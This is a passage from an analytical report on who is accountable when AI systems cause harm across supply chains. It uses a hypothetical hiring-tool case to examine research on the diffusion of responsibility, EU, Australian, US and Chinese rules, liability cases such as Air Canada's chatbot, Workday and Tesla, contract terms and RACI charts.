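People close to the customer could see more of the possible harms but still kept some distance from those harms. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients worried about flaws that would make his company look bad. But he was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, because he didn't think he should be involved.

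Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing a large program into self-contained parts so that someone working on one part can ignore how the others work. The hiring vendor could hardly build on another company's model without it. But modularity becomes a problem when engineers treat the people affected by a program as another part they can ignore. Engineers may also stop noticing their own choices. The translation engineer said that the data "was taken" from official sources, as if nobody had chosen it.

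Some participants had better reasons for not taking responsibility. One had no time set aside for thinking about responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to. At another company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, while a researcher who talked to customers thought filling them in wasn't his role. A third participant had to answer questions about secure data storage that only the IT staff could answer. A good named-owner requirement would fix all of these problems by giving the task to a suitable person with enough time. But Widder and Nafus cite earlier research in which the people who "owned" responsible-AI programmes had little ability to change anything.

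Engineers sometimes acted when they saw a harm for themselves. A client asked one participant's team to build a system to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them as idle whenever they took a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. This was probably good for the workers, but it depended on someone happening to watch the videos. The team also wasn't held accountable, since nobody had to explain the decision to anyone.

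These interviews show what people believed about their responsibilities, and some of them may have had more control than they thought. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, after which many more companies began building on other companies' models. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviewed later literature and still found modularity among four common barriers to responsible practice, along with a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture. Modularity is therefore only part of the problem, and an engineer who stops thinking in modules may still be unable to delay a release.

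Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023), in *Many hands make many fingers to point*, interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy, who also described responsibility as scattered among those who design, build, use and regulate AI. The paper pays more attention to users, who often can't challenge a system because they don't know how it works. It concludes that accountable design means building systems that people can question, challenge and adjust while using them. For the recruiter, that might mean a button that shows her 20 random CVs from below the cut-off. She might then notice the problem, but she would still need someone to report it to.

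### What practitioners worry about

Nguyen and colleagues, who described "nominal responsibility", also list 20 conditions under which, they argue, accountability cannot be achieved. They based the list on 15 papers and 27 interviews. To find the papers, they searched for research on AI and unaccountability, narrowed 472 results to 14, and followed up citations. The interviews came from a broader project, and they reanalysed them for this study. Thirteen of the interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one, and seven a mixture of social and technical.

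Two of the conditions describe where the problem of many hands occurs. Responsibility can become diffuse within an organisation, when several teams or levels of management share it, or between organisations, when suppliers and customers share it. The two conditions came up about equally often in the papers and the interviews, with 23 to 25 relevant passages for each condition in each source. One machine-learning engineer in the car industry imagined AI developers saying that they were only using someone else's component, just as an aircraft maker might blame its supplier.

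Nguyen and colleagues think the two conditions need different remedies. A company can reduce diffusion among its own teams by allocating tasks clearly and tracking them. Diffusion between companies requires changes to the arrangements between them, such as new liability rules. The logistics company could decide in one meeting who checks the ranking tool internally, but it would have to negotiate with the vendor over who tests updates.

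Practitioners may also not know the standards they are supposed to follow. Some people who build or operate AI have never come across the guidelines that professional bodies such as the ACM and IEEE publish. This came up in 20 interview passages and in none of the 15 papers. It is a serious problem for any requirement to name an owner, because owners can't carry out a duty they have never heard of, and they may not read a new standard either.

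Researchers and practitioners also emphasised different problems. The most common condition in the papers was that AI systems are opaque, which appeared in 54 passages, compared with 16 in the interviews. The most common condition in the interviews was that laws and rules are unclear, contested or inconsistent between countries, which appeared in 38 passages, compared with 18 in the papers. Unclear rules might trouble practitioners more than opaque models do. But seven interviewees had a legal perspective and could be expected to talk about rules, and the original interviews weren't designed to cover all 20 conditions.

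### Can no amount of effort restore accountability?

Nguyen and colleagues ask when accountability can't be achieved "regardless of effort". They mean that no effort can achieve it while the existing arrangement of people, systems and institutions persists, but that changing the arrangement may make it possible.

Their own ratings support this weaker reading:

| How hard the condition is to remove | Number of conditions | Example |
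|---|---|---|
| Existing measures would be enough | 3 | A designated person lacks the authority to intervene |
| Existing measures would solve part of it | 3 | People defer too readily to the system |
| Institutions or incentives would have to change | 10 | Responsibility is spread across several companies |
| Depends on the state of the law | 1 | The rules are unclear, or there are none |
| No arrangement could remove it | 3 | An AI system can't experience punishment or remorse |

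The three conditions that no arrangement could remove all concern holding the AI system itself accountable, so they give no reason to think that the vendor or the logistics company can't answer for it. Nguyen and colleagues accept this too, since they suggest making humans liable regardless of fault or restricting the use of AI where nobody could be accountable.

Nominal responsibility is among the easiest problems to fix, at least within one company. If the head of recruitment is responsible for the ranking tool but can't switch it off, the company can give her that permission the same day.

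The idea of unachievable accountability can still help companies avoid the wrong kind of effort. Sending the head of recruitment on an AI ethics course won't help if she has no authority. Nguyen and colleagues also turned their conditions into 20 questions for examining a particular system, and tried them on an AI agent called OpenClaw. A company could use the questions to work out what it needs to change before it appoints an owner.

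### Why bias is hard to pin on one supplier

Hiring tools are a detailed example of the diffusion of responsibility between companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi searched three research databases and compared the European Union's AI Act with laws in Colorado and New York City. They didn't test any tools or measure bias themselves, so their figures come from other work. One source, an analysis of 116 bias audits filed under the New York City law, found widespread under-reporting, for instance because demographic data were missing. The paper can therefore explain why bias is hard to trace, but not how often this happens.

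As in the warehouse case, bias may appear only when components work together. Suppose one company's program reads CVs and leaves the date field blank for career breaks. Another company's program ranks applicants and scores them lower when dates are missing, because missing dates often mean a careless application. The first program rejects nobody, and the second may treat men and women alike in tests on complete data. Together they give lower rankings to people who took time off for childcare, most of whom are women.

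Each company may also define fairness differently. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a CV reader that ignores protected characteristics, a ranking program that aims for equal selection rates, and an employer's cut-off that follows the four-fifths rule. Under this rule from American employment law, an employer must justify a procedure if it selects one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

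A process can fail a standard that each of its parts meets, even without any complicated interaction between them. Suppose applicants must pass three filters in a row, each from a different company, and each filter passes women at 90% of the rate at which it passes men. Every filter meets the 80% standard, but women pass all three at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the rate for men, so the whole process fails.

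In this example, each company contributed equally. If any one of them made its filter perfectly even, the overall figure would rise to 81% and the process would pass. Each company can therefore correctly say that the process would pass if one of the others fixed its filter. An investigator could understand exactly how the bias arose and still not know which company to ask to correct it.

In practice the investigator will know much less, because, as Sharma and Molamohammadi note, vendors may not keep old versions of their models and employers may not record their settings. They recommend logging the version, settings and cut-off used for each screening decision, and when each update arrived. With these records and the old versions, an auditor could often find the source of the bias by replacing one component at a time. The two also want contracts to specify who must correct which faults, by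 when and at whose expense. Such terms would settle the case of the three filters, but only if the companies agreed on them beforehand.

### Stopping a harm without being able to fix it

The employer usually has the legal duty to correct discrimination, but the vendor has the technical power to change the model. Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that this can leave the bias in place. However, an employer that can't fix a tool can often stop using it, so it helps to distinguish between the actions an owner might take in response to a harm.

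*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it and tries to put the victim back where they were, reparation compensates the victim, and prevention keeps the harm from happening. A response must be possible, and the parties must either agree to it or have no choice but to accept it.

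They illustrate this with an invented hospital case. A company updates a program that turns doctors' speech into text. The new version is better overall but mishears a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. Its mistakes enter patients' records, which another company's model uses to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The sepsis model begins to miss patients at high risk, and several hospitals stop paying for it. The company that makes it may not know the speech company exists.

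The hospital's options depend on who owns the components. If one firm owns them all, that firm can find and repair the fault more easily, but the hospital may be unable to drop one faulty feature without dropping the rest. The firm also has little reason to admit fault. If separate firms compete to supply each component, the hospital can easily switch to another sepsis model, but the new one may rely on the same faulty records.

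The third possibility is that one firm supplies all the models and an independent company runs the records system. The records company could see both changes in the models' output and their effects in hospitals, so it may be best able to notice faults early, but it couldn't repair the models itself. These are predictions about a simplified market, and Hopkins and colleagues don't test them on real hospitals.

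In the warehouse case, the head of recruitment could provide recourse at her own company, but only the vendor could fix the tool for its other customers. The vendor would have no reason to fix it if she switched the tool off without telling anyone why.

### How far the dependencies extend

The sepsis company's ignorance of its supplier would matter less if it could look up who supplies whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) try to make this possible in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, using public documents. Starting from 36 major model providers, they searched month by month for news of deals and partnerships since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. After they removed rarely mentioned organisations and unclear links, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained.

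The map suggests how little a developer can know about the uses of its models. Counting only links in which one organisation supplies another, OpenAI reaches 852 organisations in two steps. Some of these links go through a third company. According to the map, for example, ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and IBM rented OpenAI's models when its clients' applications needed a larger one. An IBM client with a complaint about such an application might have no contract with OpenAI and no obvious reason to contact it.

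The best-connected 10% of companies on the map account for about 80% of the established relationships between companies. This fits the worry that small vendors have little bargaining power over large developers, but it is only rough evidence because the map doesn't measure how much each relationship is worth.

Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status, and couldn't check the other four, mostly because the sources had become unavailable. The map's omissions are a larger weakness. It relies mainly on English-language sources, can't include private deals, and covers large model providers best because the search started with them. A small hiring vendor and its customers might not appear at all. Even a complete map of companies wouldn't show the head of recruitment which version of a model ranked her applicants on 8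 March.

### Who could own the whole system?

An owner needs more than a list of suppliers. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents a supply chain as a graph whose points are models and datasets and whose arrows show which of them contribute to which. It uses the graph to define two limits on what a company at the end of the chain can know and control. The company may know about its suppliers only up to a certain number of steps away, and a supplier may be able to make a change that the company can't undo by changing its own component.

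Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. If an update raises all scores by five points, the employer can raise its threshold to 75 and get the same shortlist. But if the update changes the applicants' ranking, no threshold will restore the old shortlist. The employer would need the old version of the model, which only its suppliers can provide.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues also show that when a company builds its explanation from its suppliers' explanations, the result becomes less accurate as the chain gets longer or as more components feed into it. In one of the paper's case studies, the developer of a hiring tool must explain the tool's predictions this way because it can't examine its suppliers' models directly. An owner could therefore give a rejected applicant a misleading explanation even if every company was honest.

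The table lists what each party in the warehouse case would need before it could reasonably own the whole system.

| Party | What it would need to know | What it would need to control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which products use its model for hiring, and how employers set them up | Whether those products may use its model or adopt an update |
| Vendor | What changed in each version, each employer's cut-off, and who gets through | When updates go live, and which settings employers may choose |
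| Logistics company | Which version produced each ranking, and how the vendor tested it | The right to delay updates, return to an old version and demand corrections |
| Recruiter | How the tool ranks people, and who is below the cut-off | The cut-off, and the power to stop the tool |

The developer is the least realistic candidate for accountable owner because it would have to monitor hiring at companies it has never dealt with, and those companies would have good reasons not to send it their applicants' data. The recruiter could get the information fairly easily, but a company that let her change the cut-off and turn the system off would be asking the most junior participant to overrule everyone else.

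The vendor comes closest to being able to fix the system because it can change the tool for every customer. The logistics company could more easily answer to applicants, since it already deals with them, and stop the harm, since it decides whether to use the tool. It wouldn't need to understand every component if it had advance notice of updates and could keep the old version until someone had tested the new one.

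Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the organisation using the AI remains primarily responsible, but regulators also assign responsibility to its suppliers. Each supplier's part would depend on what it contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The logistics company would then answer to the applicants, and the vendor would have to retest the tool after each update. The developer would have to say clearly what had changed, describing the new preference for recent skills in terms that a hiring vendor could recognise as a risk, but it would not need to know anything about warehouse planners.

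## Whom do laws and contracts name, and whom do they make pay?

In the warehouse case, no contract required the vendor to retest the tool after an update or the developer to explain what had changed, so the applicants depend on the law. Some laws specify in advance who must look after an AI system. Others determine who must compensate the victim after harm occurs, usually regardless of whose name was in a register.

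### Europe names companies

Suppose the logistics company is in Rotterdam. The European Union's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. It places most duties on the provider (here, the vendor) and fewer on the deployer (the logistics company). The developer is a third party that supplies a component.

These roles can change. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways for another company to become the provider. The company can put its own name on a high-risk system, modify the system substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Choosing a cut-off that the tool already offers probably doesn't count as any of these. But if the logistics company had skipped the vendor and told a general-purpose chatbot to rank its 600 CVs, it might well have become a provider.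 It would then have had to do the testing and documentation that the Act requires of a software company.

The original provider must help a company in this position. The July amendments specify that this help includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use might be enough, and the logistics company would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the original provider's help.

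Companies that modify a general-purpose model, rather than a system built on one, face a separate test. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few hiring vendors will use close to that much.

In the warehouse case as first told, the most useful rule is the one on suppliers, which requires the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The rule doesn't mention notice of updates, but a vendor could hardly comply without such notice. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, made breaches of this rule subject to fines. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the amended text, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide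 turnover, whichever is higher.

Two other articles apply to individuals only through their employers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That is much more than a name in a register, and it closely matches what the head of recruitment would need. But the duty belongs to the company, which would pay the fine if she turned out to be untrained. The company must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, suspend use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, and tell applicants that it is using the tool, though the article doesn't require it to tell them who she is.

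The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* requires the vendor to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, including those for testing and managing modifications. On paper, at least, this would have required the vendor to assign the job that nobody had in March.

These articles do not yet apply to hiring tools. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some uses, including employment, according to National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

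Under the regulation, a system already on the market on the later date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The vendor could therefore sell its tool in November 2027 and argue for years that each new model was a routine update. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on "substantial modification". Substantial modification is the test for becoming a provider, but the wording for older systems is slightly different, so the guidelines may not settle the argument.

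### A risk owner at the developer

The most detailed European rules on who does what inside a company are voluntary. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), written by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. They can also show it in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since 2 August 2026.

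Developers that sign the code commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, and to giving those people adequate resources. The code suggests that the executives who run research or product development own these risks, since their work creates them, and that another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor them. The monitor must not also run research or product development. Thompson's account of the Minerals Management Service, which had to both promote and police drilling, is a good argument for separating the two roles.

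METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the code, has headings for responsibilities, resources and "a healthy risk culture". These arrangements would probably not help the applicants in the warehouse case, because the code is mainly concerned with dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The executive who owns those risks is unlikely to hear about a slight preference for recent skills.

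### Governments that name officials

Australia comes closest to a full named-owner requirement. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most central government departments and agencies. Each must have an accountable official who answers for carrying out the policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* also requires each to designate an "accountable use case owner" for every use of AI within the policy's scope within 12 months, by 15 December 2026.

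The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires a use-case owner to assess the system's likely impact, monitor the system and repeat the assessment when required. The owner's name and email address go into an internal register, which the department sends to the agency every six months. A department can split the role between, say, a business manager and a technology manager, and owners can delegate their tasks.

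Splitting the role makes sense when no single person understands both the benefit rules and the software. But each manager may then wait for the other to act, unless the department records who is responsible for each task.

The standard is much vaguer about owners' powers. It recommends that accountable officials have authority and influence, and it requires owners of high-risk uses to be able to identify and manage risks, but it doesn't give an owner the right to switch a system off. It also states no penalty for an owner who does nothing, though a public servant may face discipline under other rules. Auditors will be able to use the register to find someone to contact, but a citizen whose claim was wrongly refused has no right under the standard to learn the owner's name.

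Australian agencies must also appoint a chief AI officer to lead their use of AI. If an agency gives both posts to one person, that person is supposed to promote AI use and also answer for compliance with the AI rules. Social Cyber questions whether the flexible framework will work consistently across the public service.

The United States has gone further in that direction. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 *Memo 25-21* tells federal agencies to identify a chief AI officer to "champion their agency's AI goals". Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that the officer leads on managing risk. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, these officers are meant to be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

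The chief AI officer has real power, including the power to relax safeguards. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet minimum standards for managing risk. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that the officer can waive one or more of those standards, and that the agency must make the waiver public. A journalist or a member of Congress can then at least ask why. But the officer also has a duty to promote AI, which is in tension with deciding whether a popular system should stop. Under the memo, agency heads must also let other officials accept risks on the agency's behalf, so someone other than the officer may have approved a particular system.

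Since March 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The details include the provider's name, the type of algorithm and the company's own safety assessment. Companies are also asked to name a person in charge of algorithm security when they file, so the regulator has an individual contact as well as a company. A company that refuses to correct a breach may have to suspend updates to its service and pay between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, a small amount for a large platform. A tool that ranks CVs for a single employer would probably not need a filing.

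| Rule | Who is named | Power attached to the role | Sanction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies, which must choose their own overseers | Overseers must have the "necessary" authority | Fines on the company | Applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Posts in the developer's management | Adequate resources | None of its own, but the Commission can fine breaches of the Act | Voluntary |
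| Australian policy | Officials and use-case owners, by name | No stated right to stop a system | None stated | Owners due by 15 December 2026 |
| US memo | A chief AI officer in each agency | Can waive safeguards | Agency must stop non-compliant high-impact AI | Issued April 2025 |
| Chinese filing rules | The company and a person in charge of security | Left to the company | Modest fines and suspended updates | In force since March 2022 |

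Only the EU Act both requires the overseer to have real authority and sets a heavy penalty, which falls on the company. That seems right for a first rule. The company can pay, and it can't use its overseer's lack of authority as a defence, because it should have given her that authority. Personal sanctions like those the UK's Senior Managers Regime imposes on bank executives are much harder to justify for the head of recruitment, who has so little control over a supplier.

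### "The AI did it"

A person who has suffered a loss may not need any of these registers. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. He did, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this remarkable, and in February 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision is from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but it shows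 that a customer may be able to win damages, as Moffatt did, without finding out who built the chatbot or who at the company was in charge of it.

California has since barred a version of the airline's argument by statute. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. In the warehouse case, the vendor couldn't blame the model, but it could blame the logistics company's cut-off, and the logistics company could blame the update.

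Data protection authorities in Europe reached a similar position without a special rule. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

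English law would probably reach the same result by ordinary reasoning. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a non-binding draft legal statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. In its view, AI has no legal personality, so it can't be liable for anything, and claims must be brought against people or companies. That prevents an organisation from shifting liability to its software, but it also makes some claims harder for victims. If an AI system can't commit a legal wrong, its user can't be liable for what it does in the way an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must therefore show that the company itself failed to take care.

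### Can the applicant sue the vendor?

Air Canada was the obvious defendant because Moffatt had bought a ticket from it. A rejected job applicant usually has no contract with anyone involved, and if the same tool has turned him down at a hundred companies, suing each of them is impractical. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says roughly this happened to him. He sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its software had rejected him.

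American discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company was an agent, because employers had allegedly handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them. She rejected the alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

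The ruling addressed what Mobley may argue. When Workday asked the judge in November 2026 to block the class action, no court had decided whether the software discriminated. If the theory holds, then in cases like the warehouse one, the company that can fix the tool for every customer would be directly accountable for it, and the employers would remain accountable too. The vendor's best reply would be that it only sorts, and that the employer sets the cutoff at 40. I expect that reply to work better for a vendor whose customers do look below the cutoff.

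### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some victims, who don't have to prove that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable if a defect injures someone. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

In Hopkins and colleagues' hospital case, one company's speech software made mistakes that caused errors in another company's sepsis model. An injured patient could claim against the maker of the sepsis model if the model was defective, and against the speech company if its software was. If both are liable for the same injury, the patient can recover the full amount from either. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The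 manufacturer also remains liable for defects introduced by its own later updates, even if the product was safe before them.

The directive would still give the warehouse applicants no compensation. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. The applicants would have to rely on discrimination law, under which the employer is usually the first party responsible.

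Juries can also divide fault between a user and a manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on when he reached down for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla to pay about $43 million of that plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla could still appeal.

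McGee had admitted that he wasn't watching the road, and a simple named-owner rule for cars would probably have held only him responsible. The jury instead found that a careless driver and a defective product could both be responsible for one death. But McGee's share of the compensation was about $86 million, which hardly any driver could pay. He had settled with the victims separately, and Florida law doesn't generally make one defendant cover another's share.

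### When one company can't pay

Suppose a victim loses £100,000, and a court puts 50% of the fault on the logistics company, 30% on the vendor and 20% on the developer. The vendor is insolvent and has no insurance.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The victim gets £50,000 from the logistics company and £20,000 from the developer, and loses the other £30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full £100,000 from either solvent company, which then has to recover what it can from the other. The law must also decide who bears the vendor's missing £30,000:

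| Rule | Logistics company bears | Developer bears | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | £50,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share split 5:2 by fault | £71,429 | £28,571 | £0 |
| Joint and several, missing share split equally | £65,000 | £35,000 | £0 |
| Joint and several, logistics company pays first and recovers only the developer's own share | £80,000 | £20,000 | £0 |
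| Joint and several, developer pays first and recovers only the logistics company's own share | £50,000 | £50,000 | £0 |

Splitting the missing share by fault seems fairest, because the two companies then pay in proportion to what they did. Under the rules in the last two rows, the result depends on whom the victim sued, and victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. A developer that was 20% at fault could bear half the loss.

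The case for joint and several liability is strongest against the logistics company. It chose the vendor and could have checked the vendor's accounts or insisted on insurance, while the victim could do neither. The case is weaker against a developer that has never heard of the victim's employer and may have thousands of customers like the vendor. Some American states compromise by making only the more blameworthy defendants cover other defendants' shares. In Texas, for example, a defendant must generally be more than 50% at fault. At exactly 50%, the logistics company would not have to cover the other defendants' shares, and the victim would again receive only £70,000.

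None of these rules requires a named owner, and naming one wouldn't change the figures. A register might help the victim find a defendant sooner, but naming the head of recruitment as owner wouldn't recover the £30,000 that an insolvent vendor can't pay.

### How contracts move the bill

Companies often end up paying different shares from those a court sets, because their contracts can move the cost. Suppose now that the vendor is solvent and the logistics company has paid the victim the full £100,000. Without special contract terms, the logistics company recovers £30,000 from the vendor and £20,000 from the developer, and bears the remaining £50,000 itself.

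If the logistics company's contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of £10,000, the company recovers £20,000 less and bears £70,000. If it has also promised to indemnify the vendor, meaning to cover the vendor's losses from claims about the tool, it recovers nothing from the vendor and bears £80,000. The developer may have a similar promise from the vendor, in which case it would pass its £20,000 to the vendor, which would pass it on to the logistics company. The logistics company would then bear the whole loss, although it was only half at fault.

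The victim still receives full compensation in each case, because two companies usually can't sign away a third person's claim, and the Product Liability Directive expressly prohibits it. The directive does let a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover money from a small company that supplied it with defective software. This protects small suppliers from ruin but removes some of their incentive to test. Courts in some countries can refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap between businesses.

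Contracts that make customers pay all the costs of a failure mainly weaken prevention. In the warehouse case, the vendor could have retested the tool for perhaps a few thousand pounds. If its customers must pay for all the harm, the vendor has the least financial reason to prevent it, even though it could do so most cheaply. A better contract would make each company pay for the failures it controls, so the vendor would pay for an untested update and the logistics company for a reckless cut-off.

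Regulators can push contracts in this direction. Reed and colleagues give the example of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which requires financial firms to ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers. Reed and colleagues expect more resistance over AI agents, because a supplier can't easily price a promise about behaviour it can't predict. They also note that a customer has to know what to ask for. The logistics company would have needed to think of model updates before it could demand notice of them.

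### Does the law expect too much of users?

Reed and colleagues argue more broadly that regulation is based on the assumption that its targets can foresee and control the risks of what they do, even when suppliers hold much of the necessary knowledge and control. The organisation using the system is then liable for risks it can neither understand nor manage, and it may comply only for show, by writing policies without gaining real control of the system.

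Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that New York City's Local Law 144 places every duty on employers and none on vendors, which can refuse to take part in a bias audit by citing trade secrets. An employer can therefore break the law because a vendor won't cooperate. The employer could drop the tool, but a small employer may not find a more cooperative vendor.

The argument is weaker for compensation. Reed and colleagues object that putting the whole burden on one party doesn't match where moral responsibility lies. That is a good reason not to fine a careful company heavily, but a company can owe compensation without being to blame. The logistics company chose to use the tool and gained from it, and it can insure itself and try to recover the money from its suppliers. The applicants can do none of these things. A company that can't understand a system can also decline to use it for decisions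 that matter, so it has somewhat more control than the argument implies.

The regimes that Reed and colleagues examine also don't demand perfection in practice. Data protection law makes an organisation responsible for outcomes, whatever the reason for a failure. But they observe that regulators often go easier on organisations that followed official guidance, so the real standard is closer to due diligence. They read most of a deployer's duties under the AI Act similarly. The deployer must make sure that monitoring exists, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no harm will occur.

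Their compromise of shared responsibility is correspondingly moderate. Microsoft, which supplies AI, helped to fund the research, though the proposal would add to suppliers' duties. The UK's regime for "critical third parties" is one model for bringing suppliers within regulators' reach. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, and that supplier must then assess itself every year and take part in tests. This could suit a developer whose model runs in every large bank, but not the hiring vendor, whose failures ruin individual applications without threatening a wider system. The AI Act's duties on providers and suppliers would fit the vendor better, once they apply.

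The most worrying part of the analysis is that careful monitoring produces evidence that a company knew about a problem, while a company that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. For a bank, a single finding of bias might be evidence of breaches of financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act. If the head of recruitment runs her test on 1 April and finds that the tool is marking down older applicants, she has created the strongest evidence in the case against her employer. Regulators can reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that report themselves, as the UK's data protection authority says it may. Liability without fault also helps, because a company that must pay regardless of what it knew can't save money by pleading ignorance. It can still save money if the applicants never find out, so they also need a rule that makes the company keep the logs.

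## What do studies of RACI charts and product owners show?

Laws that put duties on the logistics company mostly let it decide which employees will carry them out. Companies often record these decisions in a RACI chart, a table that shows who is Responsible for doing each task, who is Accountable for it, and who is Consulted or Informed. AI Forum New Zealand's *Establish AI Governance Ownership & Responsibilities* recommends drawing one up for tasks such as assessing risks and updating policies.

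### How the chart works

Each row of a RACI chart is a task and each column is a person or post. Several people can be Responsible (R) for doing a task, but only one can be Accountable (A) for it. *RACI Matrix*, a chart for AI projects, requires exactly one A for each activity. Bizzi's *Roles and responsibilities (RACI)*, a company's guide to its own AI governance, gives the usual reason: "If two people think they own the decision, neither does."

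The volunteer's dilemma gives this rule some support, though a second person can still be a useful safeguard. A chart can list the second person's check as a separate task with its own A.

The logistics company's chart for its hiring tool might look like this:

| Task | Head of recruitment | Recruiter | Purchasing manager | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool and agree the contract | C | – | A, R | C |
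| Set the cut-off | A, R | C | – | I |
| Read the shortlisted CVs and choose whom to interview | A | R | – | – |
| Answer applicants' complaints | C | I | – | A, R |

"Accountable" means less in a RACI chart than in Bovens's definition. The chart shows that the head of recruitment owns the choice of cut-off, but it has no column for the forum that may question her or the consequences she may face, so the A is closer to a task responsibility. The chart also doesn't record whether she has the time, information and authority to do the task.

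### The missing row

The developer and the vendor could have equally tidy charts. The next table shows only who is Accountable in each of the three companies' charts.

| Task | Developer | Vendor | Logistics company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the new model before release | Head of testing | – | – |
| Publish notes on the update | Head of documentation | – | – |
| Check the hiring tool for age bias before selling it | – | Head of product | – |
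| Retest after the developer's update | – | – | – |
| Set the cut-off | – | – | Head of recruitment |
| Choose whom to interview | – | – | Head of recruitment |

Each company's chart lists exactly one Accountable person for every task, so a manager who checked any one chart would find nothing wrong. But the retest is missing from all three. The developer's chart ends with the model's release, the vendor's ends with the sale of the tool, and the logistics company's covers only what its own staff do.

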